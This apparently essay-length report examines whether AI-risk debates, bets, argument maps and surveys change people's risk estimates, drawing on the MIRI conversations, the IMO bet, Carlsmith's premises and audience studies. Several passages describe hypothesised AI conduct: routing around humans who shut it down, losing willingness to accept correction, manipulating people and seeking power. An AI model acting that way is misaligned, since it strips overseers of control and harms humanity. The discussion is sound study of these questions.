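Yudkowsky's case for pessimism began with the claim that somebody would need to use an AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop every later AGI from destroying the world. He thought any act that could work would need a system that searches through possible futures and picks plans that reach its target. He considered such a system dangerous by default, because plans that reliably reach a target also tend to include ways around people who try to change it.

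Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared this to aiming a laser at something small and far away. A good plan refocuses the beam when there is fog and redirects it when there are mirrors in the way. Humans shutting down the AI would be another obstacle to overcome, like the fog. So the designers want a plan that can overcome nearly every obstacle but gives way to a few particular ones, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

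Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary, identifies two main cruxes, both of which Soares had raised. They were whether AI too weak to be frightening could end the period of danger, and whether such AI would be around long enough for researchers to learn from it how to align the frightening kind. Yudkowsky thought the answer to both was probably no, and Ngo seemed to think it was yes. The reader had to guess at Ngo's view because Ngo mostly asked questions. The reader also complained that Yudkowsky and Ngo spent too long on how people should reason.

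Six months later, in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), the host asked Ngo whether the conversation had changed his mind. Ngo said that explaining his views on AI governance had shown him that they lacked detail. He thought any optimism would have to rest on much more specific plans, and he had started work on a research agenda to supply them. He also said he had underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position relied on a few deep abstractions that fitted together.

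Ngo changed a sub-belief about governance, and the change had a practical effect. He also came to understand Yudkowsky's abstractions better, without coming to agree with him. Ngo, Shah and others had tried hard to find the precise argument behind Yudkowsky's remarks about utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Ngo concluded that no such argument existed yet, and that Yudkowsky was pointing towards a theory that nobody had worked out.

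Ngo gave no new risk estimate. But elsewhere in the interview he said he had "a pretty broad range of credence" about how hard alignment might be, which is almost what he had told Yudkowsky at the start. This is about the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement from the conversation, and it suggests little change. It is weak evidence, though, because his views could have shifted by 20 percentage points and he could still have described his range as "broad".

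A reader in the closing *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion* quoted a passage in which Ngo wrote that more debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. Ngo thought it better to reason from within Yudkowsky's worldview until he could rederive its conclusions, then look for clearer cruxes. He had noticed the same difficulty in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In that debate, Yudkowsky argued that an AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected slower progress across many projects.

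In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what Yudkowsky had got wrong in that old debate. According to Issawiki, Yudkowsky thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject, because Hanson's ideas had failed for more ordinary reasons than he had expected. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how messy it is to apply the idea of self-improvement to the real world. After thirteen years, Yudkowsky accepted that he had been mistaken, but his explanation of the mistake left his main view of AI intact, while Ngo's counted against it.

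#### Shah and Yudkowsky

Shah's conversation with Yudkowsky in November looks more like double crux, because Shah kept checking whether each disagreement mattered to his overall view. Shah agreed from the outset that powerful planning is frightening and that people will build AI that does it. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought partial safety measures might prevent extinction until AI became very capable. He also thought it fairly likely that AI's goals would turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the most dangerous projects.

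Shah first suggested that a major crux was whether limited AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky asked what that would look like, because he suspected that optimists imagined an AI producing a complete solution when asked how useful it was, and an AI helping with literature reviews when asked how safe it was. Shah said he meant tools for understanding neural networks, such as an assistant that labels their parts in terms people understand. Yudkowsky replied that such tools would give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Later that day, Shah concluded that this was "not in fact the crux of disagreement".

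They then discussed a story in which an AI trained on games, text and puzzles starts manipulating people. Shah doubted this would happen so quickly but expected it eventually, so the speed wasn't a crux for him either. Whether programmers would heed the warning might affect his probability of doom, but it didn't feel like the main point to him. He granted that if he shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about how hard alignment is, and nobody had already arranged to prevent a race, "we're in trouble".

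Yudkowsky and Shah still disagreed about how an AI's training carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky expected that an AI trained on easy, safe tasks and then used for powerful, dangerous ones would keep its skill at planning but lose its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either safety or danger. About a week into the conversation, he said it "might be a crux" for him whether arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms are more trustworthy than arguments about what its training selects for. He postponed discussing it.

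Ruling out several plausible cruxes in a week was useful, but the remaining one was about which kind of argument to trust. Ana and Ben could count how many pieces of sabotage the monitors caught, but Shah and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable to count. Shah could learn exactly where he and Yudkowsky disagreed without finding any reason to change his mind.

In the *AMA Discussion*, one reader suggested that a major crux was whether civilisation generally behaves sensibly, but a respondent thought disagreements about the mechanisms of intelligence were far more important. If the respondent was right, the belief about governance that Ngo said had changed wasn't the one that mattered most. Christiano, answering another question, attributed his differences with Yudkowsky to a moderate difference in how they think and a larger one in how they communicate.

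### The bet on a Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how suddenly AI would become powerful, and Cotra joined one of their conversations. Christiano expected a soft takeoff, in which companies steadily scale up technology they already have and its effects grow fairly predictably. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which AGI arrives by surprise and soon becomes able to save or destroy the world.

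Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to track whose view was supported by new developments. In October, Yudkowsky noted one item in their log as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own. In November, he brought up EfficientZero, an AI that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. But it is easy to dispute a judgment that one side makes after the event, so the two looked for something on which they could give odds in advance.

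Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly difficult to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until shortly before the world ended, when he would have little time to use the winnings. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

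They ended up with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a forum post from February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano invited him to give a figure for the hardest problem too.

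Christiano's snap judgment had been that an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach, and at one point he gave it less than 4%. He raised this to 8% within the week, after an opponent challenged him and he looked at past problems and the scores needed for medals. He described the change in a long comment on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It is a rare case of someone changing a stated number during one of these conversations. He also thought that a desire to be consistent with his earlier statements had kept the final figure lower than it should have been.

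#### What the bet could show

Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

Neither man could expect to learn much from this bet. By his own odds, Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky's, by his own odds, was 0.05 bits. Either would have needed at least twenty independent bets like this one to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano also wrote that such updates are slow going and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better.

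He also said in advance how his beliefs would change if an AI won gold, which almost nobody in these dialogues does. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Christiano's belief | February 2022 | If an AI wins gold | If none does (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | about 40% | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

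The last column is calculated with the averaging rule. With an 8% chance of gold, the first figure is (25% − 0.08 × 40%)/0.92, or about 23.7%. Gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds, while another few years without it should lower his estimate by little more than a percentage point.

#### The result

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

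Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Christiano had done better on the hardest problem, to which he had given only 4%, but Yudkowsky hadn't given a number for it, so no ratio could be calculated. Christiano had said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own terms he should have ended up somewhere below 40% and 50%. When he confirmed the result, he didn't say whether he had made those updates. His post has no matching list of updates for Yudkowsky.

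The belief behind Christiano's forecast held up better that July than the forecast itself. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the problem that neither system solved was one of these. He had mainly feared losing to a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with easy problems. Instead, he lost to language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Mowshowitz considers this more important than the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

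Christiano pointed out another difficulty before the result was known. Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's predictions that he disagreed with most. Anyone who makes dozens of predictions will get a few badly wrong, and an opponent who looks for those will tend to find them. Losing a bet chosen this way is therefore weaker evidence against a whole worldview than losing one chosen at random. Christiano didn't think this was the main explanation, though, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

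How much the result should change an observer's estimate of the risk depends on how much credit the more pessimistic man gets for it. In an invented example, an observer trusts the two men equally and believes that one's worldview implies a 90% risk of catastrophe and the other's implies 10%, so the observer's own estimate is 50%. Giving the more pessimistic man a full bit of credit makes his view twice as credible as the other's and raises the estimate to 63%. A commenter on Christiano's post thought a doubling far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would raise the estimate to 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling into a footnote.

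The two beliefs he had promised to update were about when powerful AI would arrive and how suddenly, and he didn't say how a change in either would affect his probability of catastrophe. By the time the market resolved, one commenter had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were."

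## Argument maps and belief networks

An argument map is a written record of the claims that a view rests on, which helps people keep track of why they disagree. Each claim is a node, usually drawn as a box. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change how likely the second seems. If the nodes and links also have probabilities, the map is a belief network, and a reader can change one probability and calculate the effect on the conclusion.

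### How a map could change a belief

The simplest map is a chain, in which the conclusion follows if every premise is true. Suppose Maya gives a 2% chance that AI will kill most people by 2070. She then gives a probability for each of three premises in a chain, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Maya's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | 80% |
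| If so, some of it has harmful goals that its makers can't correct | 50% |
| If so, it kills most people by 2070 | 25% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%, five times her stated total. If all three premises are true, the catastrophe has happened, so its probability can't be lower than 10%. Maya's estimates are inconsistent, and she has to change at least one of them.

She could raise her total to 10%. She could also keep the 2% and lower the last premise from 25% to 5%, or lower all three, to about 47%, 29% and 15%. Or, if she doesn't fully trust her premises, she could treat the 10% as one opinion among several. If she thinks sensible outsiders would say 0.1% and gives them four-fifths of the weight, she gets back to about 2%. The map shows that her numbers conflict, but not which of them is wrong, and both lowering her premises and giving weight to outsiders can leave her risk estimate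 at about 2%.

If Maya had started at 15%, her estimates would have been consistent, because the other five points could come from catastrophes that the chain leaves out, such as people using AI to make a weapon. A chain can therefore prove that someone's total is too low for their premises, but not that it is too high.

A map could also change beliefs by showing two people where they differ. In a chain of premises, the ratio between their totals is the product of the ratios between their estimates for each premise. If one person's total is twenty times the other's, and a single premise accounts for a factor of ten, they know to discuss that premise.

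Most serious maps are more complicated than a chain because several claims bear on the same conclusion. A yes-or-no node that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers. Few experts would be willing to estimate all the probabilities for a map with dozens of nodes.

### Cottier and Shah's map and its successor

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a well-known map without probabilities. It consists of a diagram and notes on each hypothesis. The hypotheses cover questions such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether AI will improve in a sudden jump, and whether an AI that tries to help its overseer will tend to correct its own flaws. Different answers point towards different research approaches and different ways for things to go wrong. The arrows in the diagram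 stand for "soft relations" rather than strict logic, so nobody could use the map to catch a contradiction like Maya's.

Cottier and Shah's map was meant to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They didn't ask anyone for a risk estimate before or after using it. They noted that support in the field for the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities had apparently fallen a lot in a few years, but they couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined.

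The comments on the post show how much a map can leave out. One reader asked about an arrow and was told that, after a few months, its original purpose was no longer certain. Another pointed out that the map covered technical questions but not whether AI researchers would be careful by default, which was one of Shah's own reasons for optimism.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project aimed to turn this map into a belief network. Its team, which included Cottier, added more hypotheses and built the model in software that could take probabilities from experts and simulate many futures. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the model, which covers paths to very capable AI, how fast it might improve, what safety research might achieve, and several ways of losing control.

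Getting the probabilities was harder. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts when human-level AI will arrive is little use if they understand the term differently or reject it. The researchers therefore began with a card-sorting task from anthropology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explains why, while an interviewer asks what connects the cards. At the time of the post, the team had tried this only internally.

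The team also wanted to understand the debates rather than settle them, and its plan didn't include checking whether the map changed anyone's risk estimate. So neither project provides evidence about whether mapping changes beliefs.

### Numbers on Carlsmith's premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has led to far more probability estimates, because its argument is a chain of six premises and other people can assign a probability to each. The argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power. Its definition of existential catastrophe is broader than FRI's because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

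Carlsmith put the total at 5% by 2070. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to score the same premises. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. They then discussed the questions as a team on a forecasting platform, where other superforecasters added their views. Everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023. The table gives the group's medians and the products calculated from them.

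| Premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
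| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

This example shows how an argument map can locate a disagreement. By 2023, the superforecasters thought the first three premises together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did. Their main disagreement was over what would happen once dangerous systems were in use, especially whether those systems could disempower nearly everyone. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 5% for the disempowerment premise and changed nothing else, the product of his probabilities would fall by a factor of eight, from 5.1% to 0.64%.

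Unlike the events in FRI's conditional trees, permanent disempowerment can't be observed first and discussed afterward. Carlsmith and the superforecasters can use the map to identify what to argue about, but it doesn't give them a way to settle the argument.

The superforecasters' products don't match their stated totals, but these are medians, so the mismatch doesn't prove that any one person was inconsistent. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell by about three-quarters while the median total more than tripled. New forecasters had joined and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the forecasters' overall view had little to do with their premises. The published data give only medians for 2023, so nobody can match each person's 2022 answers to later ones.

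The individual answers from 2022 are more useful for finding contradictions. About a dozen of the 21 forecasters gave totals that match the product of their premises, presumably because they had multiplied them. Two gave much higher totals. One stated 5% when the premises multiplied to 0.007%, and the other stated 15% when they multiplied to 0.4%. The question was about all six premises being true, so it is hard to defend these totals by saying that the two may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe.

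The survey asked forecasters whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a different answer from estimating the overall probability directly, partly because some people distrust arguments with many steps. This question is well suited to catching an inconsistency, but the survey asked only for the direction of any difference, not which number the forecaster would now change.

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report also scored the premises, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to at least 77%. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, gave 30% for the chain of premises, which matches the product of his individual probabilities. He gave 35–40% for existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, which explicitly accounted for routes the chain leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. Each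 reviewer gave only one set of answers, so their numbers can't show whether scoring the premises changed anyone's mind.

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith says that he moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates. He gives no new overall estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. He accepted that lower numbers from them had to make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more so. He was least inclined to defer on the last premise, which he considered partly a question of ethics.

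Answering Carlsmith's questions led one skeptic in FRI's 2023 collaboration to halve their overall forecast, but that moved it only a small part of the way to the product of their answers.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

No belief-network study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured people's risk estimates before and after they worked through a map. The fullest record of a map and a changing overall risk estimate comes from one person, Liam Robins, who was a mathematics student when he published his first estimate in June 2025.

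Robins assigned probabilities to eleven claims that, if true, would be reasons to doubt that AI will doom humanity. For example, he gave 15% to "AGI isn't coming soon" and 1% to "AI won't be a physical threat". Combined in a flowchart, his answers implied a 37.5% chance of doom. He thought this was far too high. Before he started, he had believed the chance was between 1% and 5%.

He was in Maya's position, and he chose to discount the result. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried either. This left 9% of the original figure, or 3.38%. He based the second discount on the 0.12% median of FRI's 2023 skeptics, which he took to be typical of superforecasters.

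Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability. Bayes' rule requires applying them to the odds, which would have given 5.1%.

Such a heavy discount also meant that the map had little effect on the total. An earlier version of the estimate was 2.76%. After reading a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents, Robins cut his probability that AI would share human interests by default, a central premise, from 40% to 15%. The published total rose by only about 0.6 percentage points.

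In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate from 2025, Liron Shapira went through the claims he had listed with Robins one at a time. Shapira puts the probability of doom at about 50%. Robins said he could be argued down from 30% to 20% or even 15% on whether intelligence brings moral goodness, although he first wanted to hear from someone who believed it. But his total rose from 3% to 8% only near the end, when he revised the discounts.

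A year later, Robins published a new estimate of 17.42%.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability implied by the claims | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment | Multiply by 0.09 | 40% weight on this figure, 60% on the superforecasters' 0.88% |
| Published estimate | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The 2026 estimate uses superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity. Robins dropped the other two discounts.

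The share of the rise that came from the claims depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If Robins had changed only his answers to the claims and kept the old adjustment, he would have reached 3.80%, a rise of 0.4 points. If he had changed the adjustment first, he would have gone from 3.38% to 15.53%, and the new answers would then have added 1.9 points. The claims therefore account for between 3% and 13% of the 14-point increase, and the adjustment for the rest. In log-odds, the claims account for 7% or 8%, depending on the order.

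The change in the claims was small partly because Robins had become more worried about some things and less about others. He was more confident that AI would keep improving and more doubtful that intelligence makes a system moral. But he had raised from 20% to 30% his probability that people would detect and stop a dangerous AI, because a series of alarming but limited incidents had got the attention of companies and governments.

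Some of the larger change may have come from the debate. Shapira had argued that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, since people would observe the same thing whether or not extinction was about to happen. Robins conceded at the time that his discount wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, but only offered to weaken it from 0.75 to 0.8 or 0.85. In 2026 he dropped it, reasoning partly that people could never look back on their own extinction. He didn't credit the debate, and he measured his increase from the 3.38% he had published before it, not from the 8% he had reached by the end. If the argument did persuade him, a survey on the day would have measured only a little of its effect.

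Robins describes his new 60% weight on the superforecasters as largely arbitrary. With a weight of 80%, his estimate would have been about 9%, and with 40%, about 26%. Either would have moved his estimate by about eight points, at least four times as much as a year of changes to the eleven claims did.

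## Audiences surveyed before and after a debate or talk

Most participants in the exercises so far arrived with views that others already knew about. FRI had picked its skeptics for their low risk estimates, for example, and Yudkowsky had been arguing his case for years. Audience members usually have no such record. They hear much the same arguments and answer by phone, and nobody learns whether a particular person's answer changed. If people hold on to their estimates because backing down in public is embarrassing, audience members should change their estimates more than those participants did.

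Some audiences change their beliefs more than participants do. This may be because they have no position to defend, but they also tend to know less about the subject and often hear one side at greater length, which could also explain the difference.

### An hour with Nate Soares

In March 2026, Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want.

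About 180 people attended the event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and they could answer an anonymous survey before and after it. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people with matched answers, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice.

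| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and went up.

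Eight weeks of argument in FRI's 2023 project lowered the concerned group's mean by 4.6 points. The Harvard audience moved slightly further in the opposite direction in about an hour. In log-odds, the two changes are almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.24.

Among those who knew a little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The familiarity groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't move more just because they started lower. The experts' result is much weaker evidence, because only two of the ten changed their estimates. Both went down, which would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone Soares had just impressed might have decided that they hadn't known much before. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

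Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide. A move from 41% to 59% would count as no change, while a move from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise. This is why the median rose from 50% to 70% while the mean rose by only about six points. But the ranges don't explain the whole increase. For the moderately familiar group to average a ten-point rise, the twelve who went up must have risen by an average of roughly 28 points, which is more than the width of one range. So a minority of the audience changed their estimates a lot, and most people either kept the same estimate or changed it too little to move into another range.

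The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 57% of the matched respondents put the risk at 40% or higher. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. Half of the people in the room are missing from the results, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If those 40 were unimpressed, the matched answers overstate the event's effect.

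Kestin and Soares concede that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one, even anonymously. The audience heard the case against Soares only as questions, which Soares answered, though the paper describes the conversation as two-sided. Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known a little beforehand, and people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine updating. It may be, but hearing one side argued well for an hour would probably make people more confident whether or not that side was right.

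The study has two further problems that it doesn't list. The speaker is one of its two authors, and nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later.

### The Munk Debate

A debate with two people on each side better shows what happens when the doubters get equal time. At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, and about 40 minutes of open discussion followed.

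| Vote on the motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, provisional count | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

At the start, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) notes that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. He was firmly on the worried side and had expected it to win easily, but when he counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage, he found nearly a tie. He therefore suspected that the real swing was larger than the emails suggested. His sample was small and limited to one part of the room, but the email vote may not be much more reliable.

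Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. In a separate notice, Munk Debates wrote that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but this doesn't follow from the swing, which is the share of the audience that joined a side minus the share that left it. Even if the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched.

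If 9% of each side had changed their minds, the majority would have lost about 6% of the audience and gained about 3%, for a net loss of about 3%, which is the swing that Munk Debates announced. The two teams would have been equally persuasive, in that each converted the same share of its opponents, but the side that began with more supporters would still have "lost".

The vote is also a poor measure of risk estimates. A listener who thought a 5% chance of extinction was enough to call AI an existential threat could have lowered their estimate from 60% to 5% during the debate and still voted the same way both times.

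One of von Wendt's commenters thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because they had already known and agreed with all of LeCun and Mitchell's arguments. That is sensible, since an argument that someone has already taken into account shouldn't move them again, however well a speaker puts it. A debate can therefore move people towards the side they thought argued less well.

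### Readers of a single argument

In several surveys, people gave a risk estimate, read or watched something, and gave another estimate a few minutes later. The results depended a good deal on what they read.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, reported the largest increases. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its study of 500 American and Dutch adults, who each read or watched one news item or video. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The rise was about the same as at Harvard in percentage points, but nearly twice as large in log-odds (0.49), because these participants started with much lower estimates.

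In the Observatory's follow-up study of 350 Americans in April 2023, the mean rose for all seven items. A *Time* article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down raised it by 11 points, while another *Time* article on uncontrollable AI raised it by only about four. With 50 readers per item, some of that difference is probably chance. Most of these readers were new to the idea. Before they saw anything, about 12% named AI when asked for three events that might cause human extinction, up from about 7% in December 2022.

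Everyone in these two studies saw an item about AI risk, so neither study had a comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates just because they could tell what the survey was about.

For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed each participant, all members of the American public, one of eleven short arguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates of AI risk, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them, and the mean rose by about 1.3 points. The text gave the 15% no obvious reason to be less worried. Much of the movement in both directions may have been noise, and people changed their answers more often when they used a slider, which is hard to set to exactly the same position twice.

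One of the eleven "arguments" was a decoy, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. An appeal to expert opinion was the worst. A commenter suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. The average participant had started at 24%, so 5% would have reassured many of them.

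In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The numbers are small, but they fit the difference between Harvard, where one guest argued that AI is dangerous and estimates rose, and the Munk Debate, where two people argued against the danger and the worried side lost a little support. Lay audiences seem to move towards whatever case they have just heard, so a rise after a talk is weak evidence of where the same people would end up after hearing both sides properly.

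Reading changed AI specialists' views less. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, so Field had a comparison group, which the Observatory lacked. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. They became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

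Many of these experts knew a lot about AI but little about the arguments for AI risk. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Reading the arguments for a few minutes still made no clear difference to their views. At Harvard, by contrast, people who said they knew little about the arguments moved most. Knowing the technology may make people harder to persuade even when the arguments are new to them. Field's survey could easily have missed a modest effect, though, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and it measured agreement instead of probabilities.

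### The chatbot that moved opinion by 21 points

These shifts look small beside the effect of one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject in the final survey, which moved support by 21 percentage points.

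The 21 points are a change in the share of people who supported the payment. Velez and colleagues counted anyone neutral or opposed as voting no, so a small step from neutral to mild support counted as a whole vote. On the five-point scale that people used, the conversation moved their average attitude by about half a point. An hour with a good chatbot would therefore not necessarily add 21 points to someone's estimate of AI risk.

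If 21 people in a hundred raised their risk estimate from 45% to 55%, the share who thought catastrophe more likely than not would rise by 21 points, but the average estimate would rise by only 2.1 points. The nearest equivalent at Harvard, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher, rose by eight points, from 57% to 65%.

Velez and colleagues also chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. Politicians rarely discuss it, and many Americans have no firm view. Some newcomers to AI risk probably lack firm views too, but FRI's skeptics had them after 80 hours on the subject. In the chatbot study, the open conversation also seemed to have less effect on people with stronger views, although that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

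Opinion on a payment also depends partly on what someone wants. A person can come to like the idea after hearing about a benefit they hadn't considered, without being inconsistent. A risk estimate, however, is a claim about what will happen, and it has to fit with the person's other beliefs about technology, governments and how hard it is to kill everyone.

The chatbot had another advantage over Soares, because it knew each person's position and argued against it. Soares gave one talk to a room that already leaned his way. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with almost 7,000 people that AI beat skilled human persuaders largely by producing more information faster. After coaching, the humans could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. Someone addressing 180 people can't answer each listener's doubts, let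 alone as fast as a chatbot.

Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point change straight after the conversation, so it isn't known how much of it lasted. They followed up a smaller experiment, in which a chatbot gave people a favourable view of social media, and found that about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. None of the surveys on AI risk included a follow-up.

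## What later events did to forecasts

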